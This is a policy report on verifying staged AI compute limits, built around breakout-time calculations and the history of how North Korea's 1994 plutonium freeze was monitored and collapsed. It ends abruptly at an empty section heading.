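# Verifying staged limits on AI training compute when new facilities are promised

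## What a staged limit on AI training compute is

A staged limit on AI training compute is an agreement under which a state stops some of its AI training now and receives something in return later, with each step depending on the ones before it. Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run AI models. Proposals limit it because the most capable models tend to be those trained with the most compute. These proposals borrow heavily from nuclear arms control, where governments have sometimes agreed to halt activities in exchange for new facilities later.

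Suppose that a state has several large data centres in which its companies train AI models. It agrees with a rival to stop every large training run in them, but keeps the buildings and the chips. In return, the rival promises to help build a new campus, due in three years, with 100,000 modern AI chips. The campus is meant for running finished models, for tasks such as answering office workers' questions, reading X-rays and translating. Even if nobody cheats, the state may regain all the training capacity it gave up as soon as the campus opens, because chips that run models can usually train them too.

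Training builds or improves a model by having a computer adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a vast body of examples. Inference means running the finished model. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same kind of chip can do either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that wants governments to halt the race to more powerful AI. Its *Summary* of its work on verifying AI agreements points out that if a state claims its chips only do inference, other states need a way to check. Chips specialised for inference, which some companies sell, are a partial exception. MIRI thinks they would probably be inefficient at the first and largest phase of training, if they worked at all, though a determined state might use them anyway. MIRI would prefer chips designed to make training impossible. Using only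 such chips at a facility would remove most of the difficulty of checking that no training happens there.

Without them, the campus is dual-use capacity, meaning capacity that a state builds for permitted work but could use for forbidden work. The old data centres are under a freeze, which bans using or expanding a named capacity but leaves it in existence.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplications). The speed of hardware is the number of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Speed is also commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware as fast as one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

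Two bills before the US Congress set their threshold at training runs of 10^25 operations. If each of the campus's 100,000 chips is equivalent to one H100, and assuming a training run gets 40 per cent of their nominal speed, together they would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach 10^25 in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. A run a hundred times larger would take about 290 days.

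Those figures make up most of the breakout time, the time that a party needs, after deciding to break a limit, to obtain what the limit forbids. For a limit on training it is roughly

breakout time ≈ preparation + C / (N × v × u)

where C is the size of the forbidden run in FLOP, N the number of chips, v the speed of each chip, and u the share of that speed that the run achieves. Preparation covers clearing the permitted jobs off the chips and loading data and training software. If inspectors need a month to notice a run and report it, a three-day breakout leaves them nothing to do, while 290 days leaves them plenty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay by the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, puts the stakes in terms of timing. A regime that finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained the model and copied it has supplied information, and no warning.

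### Four things to verify

The rival in the example has to answer four questions, and a good answer to one helps little with the others.

1. Does the frozen capacity stay frozen?
2. Does the builder of the new campus follow the agreed design?
3. Do the operators of the campus use it as agreed?
4. Is there anything hidden elsewhere?

How hard the freeze is to check depends on what the old data centres are still allowed to do. If they must shut down, inspectors mainly have to confirm that the chips are still in the racks and have no power. The low-tech methods MIRI lists are visiting the sites, counting the chips, examining them for tampering and leaving cameras behind. MIRI thinks states could begin this almost immediately with current technology, provided they let the inspectors in. If the old centres may keep running inference, the freeze covers only training, and inspectors have to check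 how operators use the chips, just as they do at the new campus.

Verifying construction means checking the parts that go into the campus. The number and type of chips determine its computing speed. Cabling also matters because large-scale training needs very fast connections between clusters of chips, and MIRI mentions limiting those connections as one way to limit training. Inspectors also have to follow the chips on their way to the site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, warns that someone could smuggle or alter chips before they reach a secure enclosure. Chips that disappear in transit may become hidden computing capacity elsewhere.

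The scientists are least sure about verifying how compute is used. The UN board says verifiers could check the split of compute between training and inference today or in the near future. It also reports that there is no consensus on whether mechanisms inside the hardware could ever satisfy rival states. Optimistic experts estimate that this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

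Hidden capacity, meaning undeclared chips or facilities, grows more attractive as the other checks improve. MIRI notes that close monitoring of large data centres gives a would-be cheater a reason to spread a training run over many small ones. The cheater may not need to own them, because, as the UN board points out, developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. Hidden chips also shorten the breakout time of the declared ones, because they add to N in the formula.

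### Limits on runs, on speed and on power

What counts as a breach depends on what the agreement limits, and the proposals differ on this more than their common vocabulary suggests.

A limit on a single training run sets a ceiling in FLOP. In Daley's reference case, a variant of this limit, the United States and China would declare in advance any run above an agreed size, and an undeclared run above that size would be a violation. Under such a limit, the new campus could hold a million chips without violating it until someone started a prohibited run, so verification depends entirely on checking how the chips are used. Daley lists three further problems. A developer can divide a run among firms or countries, so verifiers must work out whether the parts form a single run and whose it was. Better algorithms let a run below the ceiling produce a model that the ceiling was meant to prevent. Some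 models also gain new abilities from extra computation at inference, without a new training run, so a campus that does only inference might still undermine the purpose of the freeze.

A limit on installed speed, in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, applies to what the hardware could do, regardless of its current use. Such a limit is useful because speed multiplied by time gives operations, so capping speed sets a minimum breakout time. The promised campus conflicts with this limit. If its chips count, the state can accept the campus only by retiring other chips. If the agreement exempts them as inference chips, the ceiling in practice rises by the size of the campus. The counting rule settles this by specifying what counts towards the limit and from when. A chip might count when it leaves the factory, when it arrives, or when someone switches it on, and the choice matters a good deal in a three-year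 project.

A limit on buildings or electric power is the crudest of these and the easiest to see from outside, because data centres are large and need substations and cooling plant. But power is a poor measure of training capacity over time, because each generation of chips tends to do more arithmetic with the same electricity. A state could stay within its power limit and still double its FLOP/s by replacing old racks with new ones. Total power also reveals little about whether the chips are training models or serving customers, though MIRI thinks the pattern of power draw might show this.

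Negotiators can combine a ceiling on speed with a ceiling on runs. That seems sensible for the campus in the example, because the ceiling on speed would keep the breakout time long and the ceiling on runs would define what a breach is.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No state is publicly known to have accepted a limit on training compute, staged or otherwise. The United States and China, which matter most here, have agreed to talk and to warn each other.

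At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The November agenda was also modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

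Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough but, by the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. A day later, Trump said that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. At the same briefing, Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If that became policy, it would rule out the most obvious way for Washington to keep a promise like the one in the example.

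Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This understanding concerns the use of finished systems in war, not their training. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) puts the next meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

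The closest proposals to a legal limit are the two American bills with the 10^25 threshold, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House bill would forbid developers to train, modify or fine-tune systems above the threshold until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Both bills are in committee. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to trigger extra duties, and a developer who meets them may train above it. The Trump administration's voluntary accord with six AI companies has milestones for auditors and internal controls, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists none for training. Britain wants a G20 compact on AI in 2027. The principles in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI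 could outpace human control, calls for global action* include independent verification of AI development but no ceiling on compute. Anthropic's chief executive said in a post, reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, but that delay does not bind any government.

### Why arms agreements serve as evidence, and where compute differs

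There is no compute agreement to study, so the evidence about staged bargains has to come from agreements on other things. The most important is the Agreed Framework of 1994, in which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in exchange for a promise of two power reactors. The comparison has some physical basis. The UN board argues that compute, unlike data and algorithms, can be detected, counted and withheld, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

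Daley takes from arms control its methods for working out what one side can observe and what inspections give away. In the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. Daley expects the same dispute over compute, but he does not assume that the motives are the same. Some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting rough parity, and a state that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the AI race has much less reason to accept limits. Trump's explanation in September for keeping China at a distance, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", is a clear example of this reasoning.

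Plutonium forms in reactor fuel over months, and a state must then separate it chemically in a heavily shielded plant. Once inspectors have sealed it in a store, it changes little, because the main weapons isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Chips are easier to move, since a server with eight H100s weighs around 130 kilograms and a lorry can carry many such servers.

Chips also become outdated. The UN board estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. If that pace held for the three years that the example's campus takes to build, the largest runs would grow 64-fold while the capacity of the frozen data centres stayed the same. The state would give up less with each year of the freeze, and the campus would open with chips that were current at the time. This inference from the trend suggests that a staged limit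 on compute could fail once the campus opens as planned, even if every party complies.

The last difference is that operators can switch a cluster from inference to training by loading different software, without changing how the building looks. The nuclear record is therefore likely to be a better guide to freezing old plants and supplying new ones than to working out what a running data centre is doing.

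## How North Korea's 1994 nuclear freeze was monitored, and why the deal collapsed

Under the Agreed Framework, the freeze began immediately, while the replacement reactors were due years later. The freeze lasted eight years, and on-site inspectors were confident that it held. The replacement reactors never opened, and in the winter of 2002–03 North Korea began restarting the frozen facilities.

### The bargain

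This was the second time North Korea had been promised reactors. *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001) recounts that the Soviet Union persuaded it to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 by offering two light-water reactors, the common type of power reactor, cooled by ordinary water. Treaty members that have no nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and they open their nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea later said that it could not pay even for the site survey, and Russia withdrew the offer at the end of 1991, before North Korea's talks with Washington.

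The talks grew out of a dispute over how much plutonium North Korea had already made. In 1992 North Korea reportedly declared about 90 grams, separated in a single operation from damaged fuel rods. IAEA inspectors concluded that it had separated plutonium several times since 1989. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended that notice a day before it took effect. In May 1994 it removed the fuel from its small power reactor without setting aside the rods that the inspectors wanted to measure.

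The *Agreed Framework* (1994) gave North Korea one month to freeze its graphite reactors and related plants. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, lists five facilities: a working 5-megawatt reactor, a plant that made fuel rods, a reprocessing plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, and two unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts. In return, the United States would organise a consortium to supply two light-water reactors, totalling about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was complete, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the lost energy. North Korea would finish dismantling the frozen plants only when the new reactors were complete.

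Most of the plutonium production capacity that the freeze stopped was still unbuilt. In *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (38 North, 2015), the arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis quotes a 2002 CIA estimate that the small reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year and the two unfinished reactors together about 275 kilograms.

### Watching the frozen plants

The IAEA had not signed the deal, but in November 1994 the UN Security Council asked it to monitor the freeze, and the agency's board agreed. Inspectors toured the sites from 23 to 28 November and confirmed that the three working plants had shut down and that construction had stopped at the two unfinished reactors. From then on, the agency kept staff in the country continuously.

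Inspectors relied mainly on seals, according to GAO. Seals show whether someone has opened a valve or started a machine, though they do not prevent it. Inspectors put them on equipment throughout the frozen plants, checked them often, and set up video cameras. Where North Korea refused seals, inspectors visited at 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. At the unfinished reactors, they took baseline photographs and returned a few times a year to take new ones for comparison. North Korea could not do maintenance, or move nuclear material or equipment within the frozen sites, unless inspectors watched or had agreed to another arrangement.

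These monitoring methods could be simple because a frozen plant should show almost no activity. Inspectors rarely had to decide whether the activity they saw was permitted, and nearly any change was a reason to ask questions.

The used fuel from the small reactor was more worrying than the buildings, because it already contained enough plutonium for several bombs. American-funded work to pack the roughly 8,000 rods into canisters began in April 1996 and ended in April 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Inspectors confirmed that the rods had been in a reactor, but North Korea did not let them measure how much plutonium was inside.

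GAO's finding that the freeze held rests on thin evidence for an audit. GAO took the finding from the IAEA, did not try to contact North Korean officials, and could not see eight cables that the State Department withheld. But later evidence supports it. *Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence 2020), a Georgetown University scholar's study of the deal, reports that the two unfinished reactors were in ruins by the time the deal collapsed, so nobody had been secretly finishing them.

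### What the inspectors could not settle

GAO found four gaps in the monitoring, and North Korea had an argument ready for most of them.

North Korea never satisfactorily accounted for the parts it had made for its unfinished reactors. The freeze covered the buildings and the graphite blocks that would be stacked around the fuel to form each reactor's core. North Korea said it had made about half of the blocks for the 50-megawatt reactor and none for the 200-megawatt one. But the American defence secretary had told Congress that the reactors were on course for completion in 1995 and 1996. If so, all the blocks for the smaller one should already have existed. North Korea replied that it had stopped making parts in July 1993, when it began discussing replacement reactors with the United States. That is plausible, but the inspectors could not rule out a hidden store of blocks.

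The reprocessing plant contained machines called mixer-settlers, which separate plutonium from uranium and waste. North Korea said that it had to run them regularly so that they would still work if the deal collapsed. The IAEA let it do so for a short time each month while inspectors watched. The rest of the time, the agency relied on short-notice visits and could not be sure that the machines stayed off. In January 1996 North Korea agreed to a demonstration of sensors that detect the vibration and magnetic signals of the machines' motors, and the IAEA expected to install them in mid-1998. Even with sensors, letting North Korea keep the machines in working order helped it to keep its breakout time short.

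The liquid waste in tanks at the same plant contained a chemical record of past plutonium production. Seals and cameras were not enough to monitor it, because the tanks connected to a maze of pipes that inspectors could not reach. North Korea said the valves were closed. To detect whether anyone was removing or diluting the liquid, the IAEA wanted to install instruments in the tanks to measure its level and density, but North Korea refused every request.

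Inspectors also had trouble getting regular access to some of the technical buildings. North Korea said it had agreed to freeze only buildings directly related to its nuclear programme, and it considered visits to other buildings case by case. American officials had no evidence that anyone was misusing these buildings. They thought the IAEA was worried about the precedent.

State Department officials told GAO that these problems were not central because the programme was still frozen. They were right about the freeze, but the waste tanks mattered for determining how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1994. The Framework postponed that question for years, and the evidence deteriorated in the meantime.

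Inspectors can measure the total plutonium in used fuel at almost any time. To work out when the fuel went into the reactor and how long it stayed there, they need to measure fission products, many of which decay within a few years. In September 1995 the IAEA warned that delay would reduce accuracy and raise costs. By 1998 the isotopes that inspectors needed were "dying out", and the alternative was to ship corroding rods abroad and cut them up. The agency said repeatedly that any chance of verifying North Korea's past nuclear activity "might be lost".

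North Korea answered that the request was premature, and the Framework's text gave it grounds to say so. The Framework required North Korea to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities at a later stage. It also required "full cooperation" with monitoring of the freeze, but it did not mention preserving evidence in the meantime. American officials told GAO that this duty was implicit, but North Korea did not accept that, and no clause stated it. May and colleagues point out that, during the delay, inspectors could confirm year after year that nothing was happening at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, but they became less able to reconstruct what had happened there.

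### Tunnels and centrifuges

The inspectors' routine covered declared places. The two biggest disputes of the following years were about places that North Korea had not declared.

In 1998 the US Defense Intelligence Agency suspected that North Korea was building an underground reactor near the village of Kumchang-ri, and the suspicion leaked to the *New York Times*. The Framework did not yet oblige North Korea to accept special inspections of undeclared sites, so Washington had to negotiate access separately. According to Lewis in 38 North, the American inspectors found a grid of tunnels that was unsuitable for a reactor and badly laid out for reprocessing, and they could not work out what it was for.

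The suspicion about Kumchang-ri did damage before anyone could check it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology, *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, records that Congress cut the $35 million budget for fuel oil in September 1998, citing Kumchang-ri and a North Korean missile test the month before. Congress restored the money in October with new conditions. May and colleagues treat the episode as a warning that false alarms reduce the credibility of whoever raises them. Still, a quick, agreed visit settled the main question, which was much better than leaving the suspicion in place.

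The other suspicion, that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, turned out to be correct. Enrichment uses fast-spinning centrifuges to raise the share of the uranium isotope that can fuel a bomb. It needs no reactor or reprocessing plant, so the seals and cameras at the frozen sites could not have detected it. Lewis says the Clinton administration knew of the work and pressed Pakistan, the source of the centrifuge technology, to cut North Korea off. The crisis of 2002 was caused by intelligence about the scale of North Korea's purchases, which suggested a much more advanced programme.

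The *Agreed Framework* banned enrichment only by reference. It does not mention enrichment, but it commits North Korea to take steps to implement its 1992 declaration with South Korea, which bans enrichment on both sides. The Framework provided no way to check this ban until North Korea had to come into full compliance with the IAEA.

### The order of steps

Under the deal's central condition, North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA when a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before it received any "key nuclear components". A later supply agreement defined both terms. A significant portion meant that the containment structure, turbine and auxiliary buildings of the first reactor were in place. Key nuclear components were parts of the reactor itself, such as the pressure vessel and control rods.

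May and colleagues set out the full sequence in seven steps. The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in 1995 to build the reactors.

| Step | KEDO | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes a significant portion of the project | Keeps the freeze |
| 2 | Holds back the key nuclear components | Satisfies the IAEA about all its nuclear material, past and present |
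| 3 | Starts delivering key components for the first reactor | Starts sending its used fuel abroad |
| 4 | Completes the first reactor | Finishes sending the fuel |
| 5 | Prepares for the second reactor | Starts dismantling the frozen plants |
| 6 | Delivers key components for the second reactor | Dismantles in proportion |
| 7 | Completes the second reactor | Finishes dismantling |

Each side held back something the other wanted until the middle of the deal. American officials told GAO that if North Korea broke the agreement at step 2, it would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors. They thought North Korea saw its unexplained nuclear history as leverage to make the United States deliver. But the used fuel, the material closest to a bomb, was to stay in North Korea until step 3, so it remained there while the project was delayed.

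The schedule also left too little time for inspections. May and colleagues estimate that the IAEA would need two to four years to complete step 2, even with full cooperation. KEDO had planned for a few months, and the fixed-price construction contract assumed the same. Even if North Korea had been honest, construction would therefore have halted for a long time and at great expense unless it let inspectors start early, which it had no duty to do and did not do. When the deal was signed, American officials expected the IAEA's work to begin in about 1999. By 2001, May and colleagues did not expect step 1 to be complete before 2004, a year after the whole project was supposed to be finished. On those estimates, the IAEA could not have completed step 2 before 2006.

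### Late reactors and a quick collapse

The reactors were late from the start. The Framework called for best efforts to conclude a supply contract within six months, but it took fourteen. NTI dates the groundbreaking at Kumho, on the east coast, to August 1997. KEDO's members did not agree on how to share the cost until November 1998, when South Korea agreed to pay up to 70 per cent and Japan the equivalent of $1 billion. Japan had suspended its funding for several weeks that autumn after North Korea fired a missile over Japanese territory. The main construction contract followed in December 1999. General Electric then declined to supply the turbine generators because Congress had forbidden the government to cover an American supplier's liability for an accident. Two Japanese firms replaced it. Workers poured the first concrete for the main buildings on 7 August 2002. By then, according to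 the Arms Control Association, the first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008.

Most of the oil did arrive, though shipments were irregular and sometimes late because Congress was slow to pay for them. By November 2001, KEDO had delivered more than 2.91 million tons in a little under seven years. That was nearly six years' worth at the full rate, and the period included the build-up to that rate.

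North Korea had very little recourse under the Framework if the reactors were late. The text set 2003 as a "target date", with no interim dates and no penalty for delay. The chief American negotiator told GAO that the United States had not wanted to commit to a specific schedule. South Korea and Japan were paying for the reactors that the United States had promised. North Korea's one real remedy was to threaten to restart its plants, and it threatened to abandon the deal in 1998 and again in February 2001.

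The United States said that North Korean officials had admitted at a meeting on 4 October 2002 to having an enrichment programme. North Korea denied having said so, although the Arms Control Association reports that it later acknowledged the programme. On 14 November KEDO's board suspended oil deliveries from December. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart the frozen plants, and by 31 December, less than seven weeks after the board's decision, it had expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also restarted the small reactor and separated the plutonium from the canned fuel.

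Because of the inspectors, the world knew within days that the freeze was over and roughly how much plutonium North Korea could extract from the fuel. But the seals and canisters could not stop North Korea from using the fuel once it had decided to.

The construction site stayed open for three years after the freeze ended. KEDO suspended work in December 2003, withdrew its last workers on 8 January 2006 and terminated the project on 31 May 2006, citing North Korea's failure to take the steps that the supply agreement required. According to NTI, KEDO had spent $1.56 billion of a planned $4.6 billion, including $1.13 billion from South Korea. North Korea kept about $44.5 million worth of equipment and facilities, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006.

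### Cheating or late delivery?

People who blame North Korea have strong evidence. The country ran a secret programme that the 1992 declaration ruled out, and KEDO's board called this a clear and serious violation in November 2002. Two American officials who negotiated with North Korea, Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, told Lawrence that its cheating alone caused the collapse. On a harsher version of this view, North Korea planned to cheat from the beginning and used the deal to buy time.

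Others point out that the United States did not keep its side of the deal either. It contributed nothing to building the reactors, and the Clinton administration had assured Congress that U.S. payments to KEDO would total less than $30 million a year. North Korea had complained for years that Washington was not serious.

The dates don't neatly fit either the view that late reactors drove North Korea to enrich uranium or the view that it planned to cheat all along. Lawrence puts the revival of the enrichment work in 1997, the year of the groundbreaking for the reactors. The reactors were already behind schedule, but the worst of the delay was still to come, so late delivery is at best a partial explanation for why the programme began. 1997 is also an odd starting date for a long-planned deception, since North Korea had proposed the reactor trade four years earlier. Lawrence thinks the programme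 was a hedge to keep some leverage in case the deal failed, but the dates are also consistent with simple opportunism.

Who ended the deal is a separate question from who broke it first. Lewis has no doubt that the centrifuges were a second route to the bomb. But he argues in 38 North that the Bush administration could have kept the plutonium freeze and negotiated a further agreement on enrichment, much as its predecessor had been trying to do with missiles. Some officials preferred to leave the deal. John Bolton, then in charge of arms control at the State Department, later wrote that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for". Lewis seems right insofar as stopping the oil shipments ended the plutonium freeze and did nothing about the centrifuges. However, he also doubts that a different president could have saved the deal.

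### Were the reactors a reward?

Lawrence argues that the reactors were a way to make a promise believable, and that both accounts misread the deal by treating the reactors as compensation.

He starts from what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which two sides would both prefer a bargain but cannot reach one because one of them would later have a reason to break it. North Korea wanted normal relations with the United States, and the Americans were talking to it only because of its plutonium. If it gave up the plutonium in exchange for a written promise, Washington might have no reason to keep the promise afterwards. North Korea therefore needed the United States to do something costly and irreversible.

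A nuclear reactor suits that purpose because about 70 per cent of the cost of nuclear power comes from construction. Whoever pays for the reactor has spent most of the money before it produces any electricity, and gets value for it only if the plant then runs for decades. North Korea would also be committed, because it could not make the enriched fuel and would need foreign help with operation, safety and insurance. Once its economy depended on the reactors, losing that fuel or help would damage it. Each step in the sequence was similarly hard to reverse. KEDO could stop building and North Korea could restart its small reactor, but the money already spent could not be recovered, and the frozen plants were decaying.

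North Korea's insistence on light-water reactors is strong evidence that the deal was not a straightforward trade of plutonium for power. If North Korea had simply wanted electricity, both it and the Americans should have preferred power stations that burn coal or oil, which were cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to its weak grid. The reactors needed a major upgrade of that grid, which nobody had agreed to pay for. Yet North Korea made them one of its main demands. May and colleagues report that it rejected an offer of conventional power stations, and critics in Congress found its choice baffling.

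North Korea's choice of reactors is weaker evidence for Lawrence's alternative, because several other motives would also explain it. Reactors bring prestige, and they produce plutonium, although in a less convenient form. Samore remembered the North Koreans explaining, when pressed, that Kim Il-sung had said so. A government playing for time would also have liked the reactors, because every year of construction put off the inspections. Lawrence answers this last suspicion by arguing that a regime bent on getting a bomb would hardly give up an advanced plutonium programme to gain time for a uranium programme that barely existed. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, because North Korea kept the used fuel and a working reprocessing plant throughout. It did give up its two large reactors, and Lawrence calculates that by the end it had lost more than 98 per cent of its prospective plutonium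 capacity.

The argument about who would pay for the reactors fits Lawrence's theory better than it fits the rival theories. North Korea risked the whole deal over whether the reactors would be American or South Korean, which would matter far more to a government that wanted the United States to be committed than to one that only wanted electricity. Robert Gallucci, who led the American delegation, told Lawrence that the project would have meant that the United States was "hardwired in". But South Korea and Japan put up most of the money, and Washington could withdraw with little to lose. South Korea had invested the most, and NTI records that it was reluctant to suspend construction in 2003. One would expect that reluctance if sunk costs create commitment, but South Korea also feared that a suspension would escalate the crisis on its border.

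Lawrence's sources have limits that he partly acknowledges. He interviewed American officials about twenty years afterwards, and they had reason to remember a coherent strategy. None of them described the whole strategy he sets out. For the North Korean side, he relies on public statements, declassified American documents and what foreign visitors heard. The clearest public statement, which called the reactors "a physical guarantee" of confidence-building, dates from September 2006, when KEDO had already cancelled them and the claim was also convenient.

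### How far one case goes

The monitoring is the most useful part of this case. For eight years, inspectors with simple equipment kept track of a freeze in a secretive and often obstructive country, and no one has shown that they missed a restart. This one success proves that such monitoring can work, but not how often it would. The inspectors were also monitoring plants that had stopped, not plants that were allowed to keep operating.

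The collapse is harder to explain because North Korea's secret programme and the reactor delays overlapped for five years, and each gave the other side a reason to do less. Nobody can say whether prompt delivery would have kept North Korea in compliance, or whether it would have taken the reactors and gone on enriching uranium. Lawrence reports that North Korea's nuclear activity rose and fell with KEDO's fortunes, but that pattern is suggestive at most, since it comes from one country and a handful of turning points.

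The deal ended partway through the first of its seven steps, so much of the design was never tested. That includes the cleverest element of the sequence, the exchange of used fuel for reactor parts. In 2000 the IAEA's head of safeguards expected the deal to break down at the second step, when North Korea would have to open the suspected waste sites, and he may well have been right.

The parties were also unusual. North Korea was poor, isolated and dependent on others for what it had been promised, and the state that made the promise was not the one paying for it. The United States and China would be far more equal in a deal about compute. None of these sources discusses AI, so applying their findings to it is an inference. The case also cannot show how well inspectors would have coped with a finished facility, because neither reactor received its nuclear components.

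## Whether the promised reactors would have undone the freeze

Neither of the promised reactors ever ran, so the argument about what they would have done rests on calculation. Critics in Congress thought the exchange would leave North Korea better able to make bombs than before. The *Cox Report on DPRK Aid* (2000), from the House Policy Committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, carried the heading "Enough Plutonium to Build 65 Nuclear Bombs A Year". A few months earlier the committee had said this much plutonium was more than five times what North Korea could have made with the plants it was building for itself.

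### Sixty-five bombs, compared with what?

In *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*, Albright and Higgins (2000), two analysts at an American research institute, accepted the figure of 65 bombs but disputed the comparison. They agreed that the two light-water reactors would make about 500 kilograms of plutonium a year. A crude bomb takes about 8 kilograms of the plutonium that power reactors normally make, so a year's output would be enough for 60 to 65 bombs.

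But the committee had left out the largest reactor that North Korea was building, the 200-megawatt one at Taechon. Albright and Higgins estimated that North Korea's three reactors would together have made about 280 kilograms of plutonium a year if they achieved 85 per cent of their full output, or about 210 kilograms if the two larger ones managed only 60 per cent. All of it would have been weapon-grade, which is better for bombs. At the 5 kilograms per bomb they assumed, that would have been enough for 40 to 55 bombs a year.

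| What North Korea would have had without the deal | Bombs a year | New reactors' output as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Only the small reactor that ran until 1994 | about 1 | about 60 |
| The committee's comparison, without Taechon | under 13 | more than 5 |
| All three reactors, with Taechon run for electricity | 20–30 | 2–3 |
| All three reactors making weapon-grade plutonium | 40–55 | 1.1–1.6 |

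The new reactors are the same in every row, and only the baseline changes. They would multiply North Korea's capacity many times over compared with what was running in 1994, but would increase it modestly at most compared with what the country might have finished by 2000.

The later baseline seems fairer because most of the capacity that the freeze stopped was still unbuilt, but it is also a guess. Albright and Higgins thought all three reactors could probably have been making weapon-grade plutonium by about 2000. If North Korea was telling the truth about its graphite blocks, that date looks optimistic for Taechon, the reactor that contributes most to the total.

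The figure of 40 to 55 bombs also depends on North Korea being able to extract all that plutonium from the used fuel. Albright and Higgins themselves say that its reprocessing plant could separate 60 to 70 kilograms a year, and that a nearly finished second line would have doubled that. At 5 kilograms per bomb, the enlarged plant could have separated enough plutonium for 24 to 28 bombs a year. North Korea would have had to expand the plant again, or build another, to separate all the plutonium its reactors made.

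Timing favours the deal more clearly. Albright and Higgins expected the first light-water reactor to start in 2007 and the pair to begin discharging 500 kilograms of plutonium a year by the end of 2010. Without the freeze, the three old reactors would by then have produced enough plutonium for 500 to 700 bombs. Even with the new reactors producing enough for 65 bombs a year and the old ones enough for 40, the new reactors would have needed another 20 years to catch up.

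### From used fuel to a bomb

When uranium-238 in a reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons, it first produces plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb designers want. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of that plutonium absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously. Those neutrons can start a bomb's chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows apart before it reaches its full yield.

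Weapon-grade plutonium is at least 90 per cent plutonium-239. Fuel would normally have stayed in the promised reactors for four and a half years, and May and colleagues estimate that the plutonium in it would then have been about 57 per cent plutonium-239. A state can still make a bomb from such material, but the bomb is harder to design and less reliable.

Separating the plutonium would also have been harder. The small reactor at Yongbyon used uranium metal in a magnesium casing, which dissolves easily. Light-water reactors use ceramic fuel inside long zirconium alloy tubes. Each fuel assembly holds 236 tubes and weighs more than 600 kilograms. Even after 15 years of cooling, according to May and colleagues, an assembly would give an unprotected person a metre away a lethal dose within an hour, so a plant has to chop up the tubes by remote control before it can dissolve the fuel. North Korea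 would have needed a new front end for its reprocessing plant to do this. Albright and Higgins note that Britain and France had trouble making the same change, despite years of experience with the easier fuel.

The supply agreement added legal barriers. North Korea promised never to reprocess the reactors' fuel, and KEDO could require it to send used fuel abroad as soon as that was technically possible. May and colleagues think operators could move the fuel fairly routinely after two or three years of cooling. The two reactors together would have made 500 kilograms of plutonium a year, so even with prompt removal, roughly 1,000 to 1,500 kilograms would have remained in North Korea's cooling ponds.

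Some of these barriers would have been more durable than others. If North Korea had expelled the inspectors and kept the fuel, its promises would have done little to restrain it, but it would still have had to cut up and dissolve the fuel.

### Fuel taken out early

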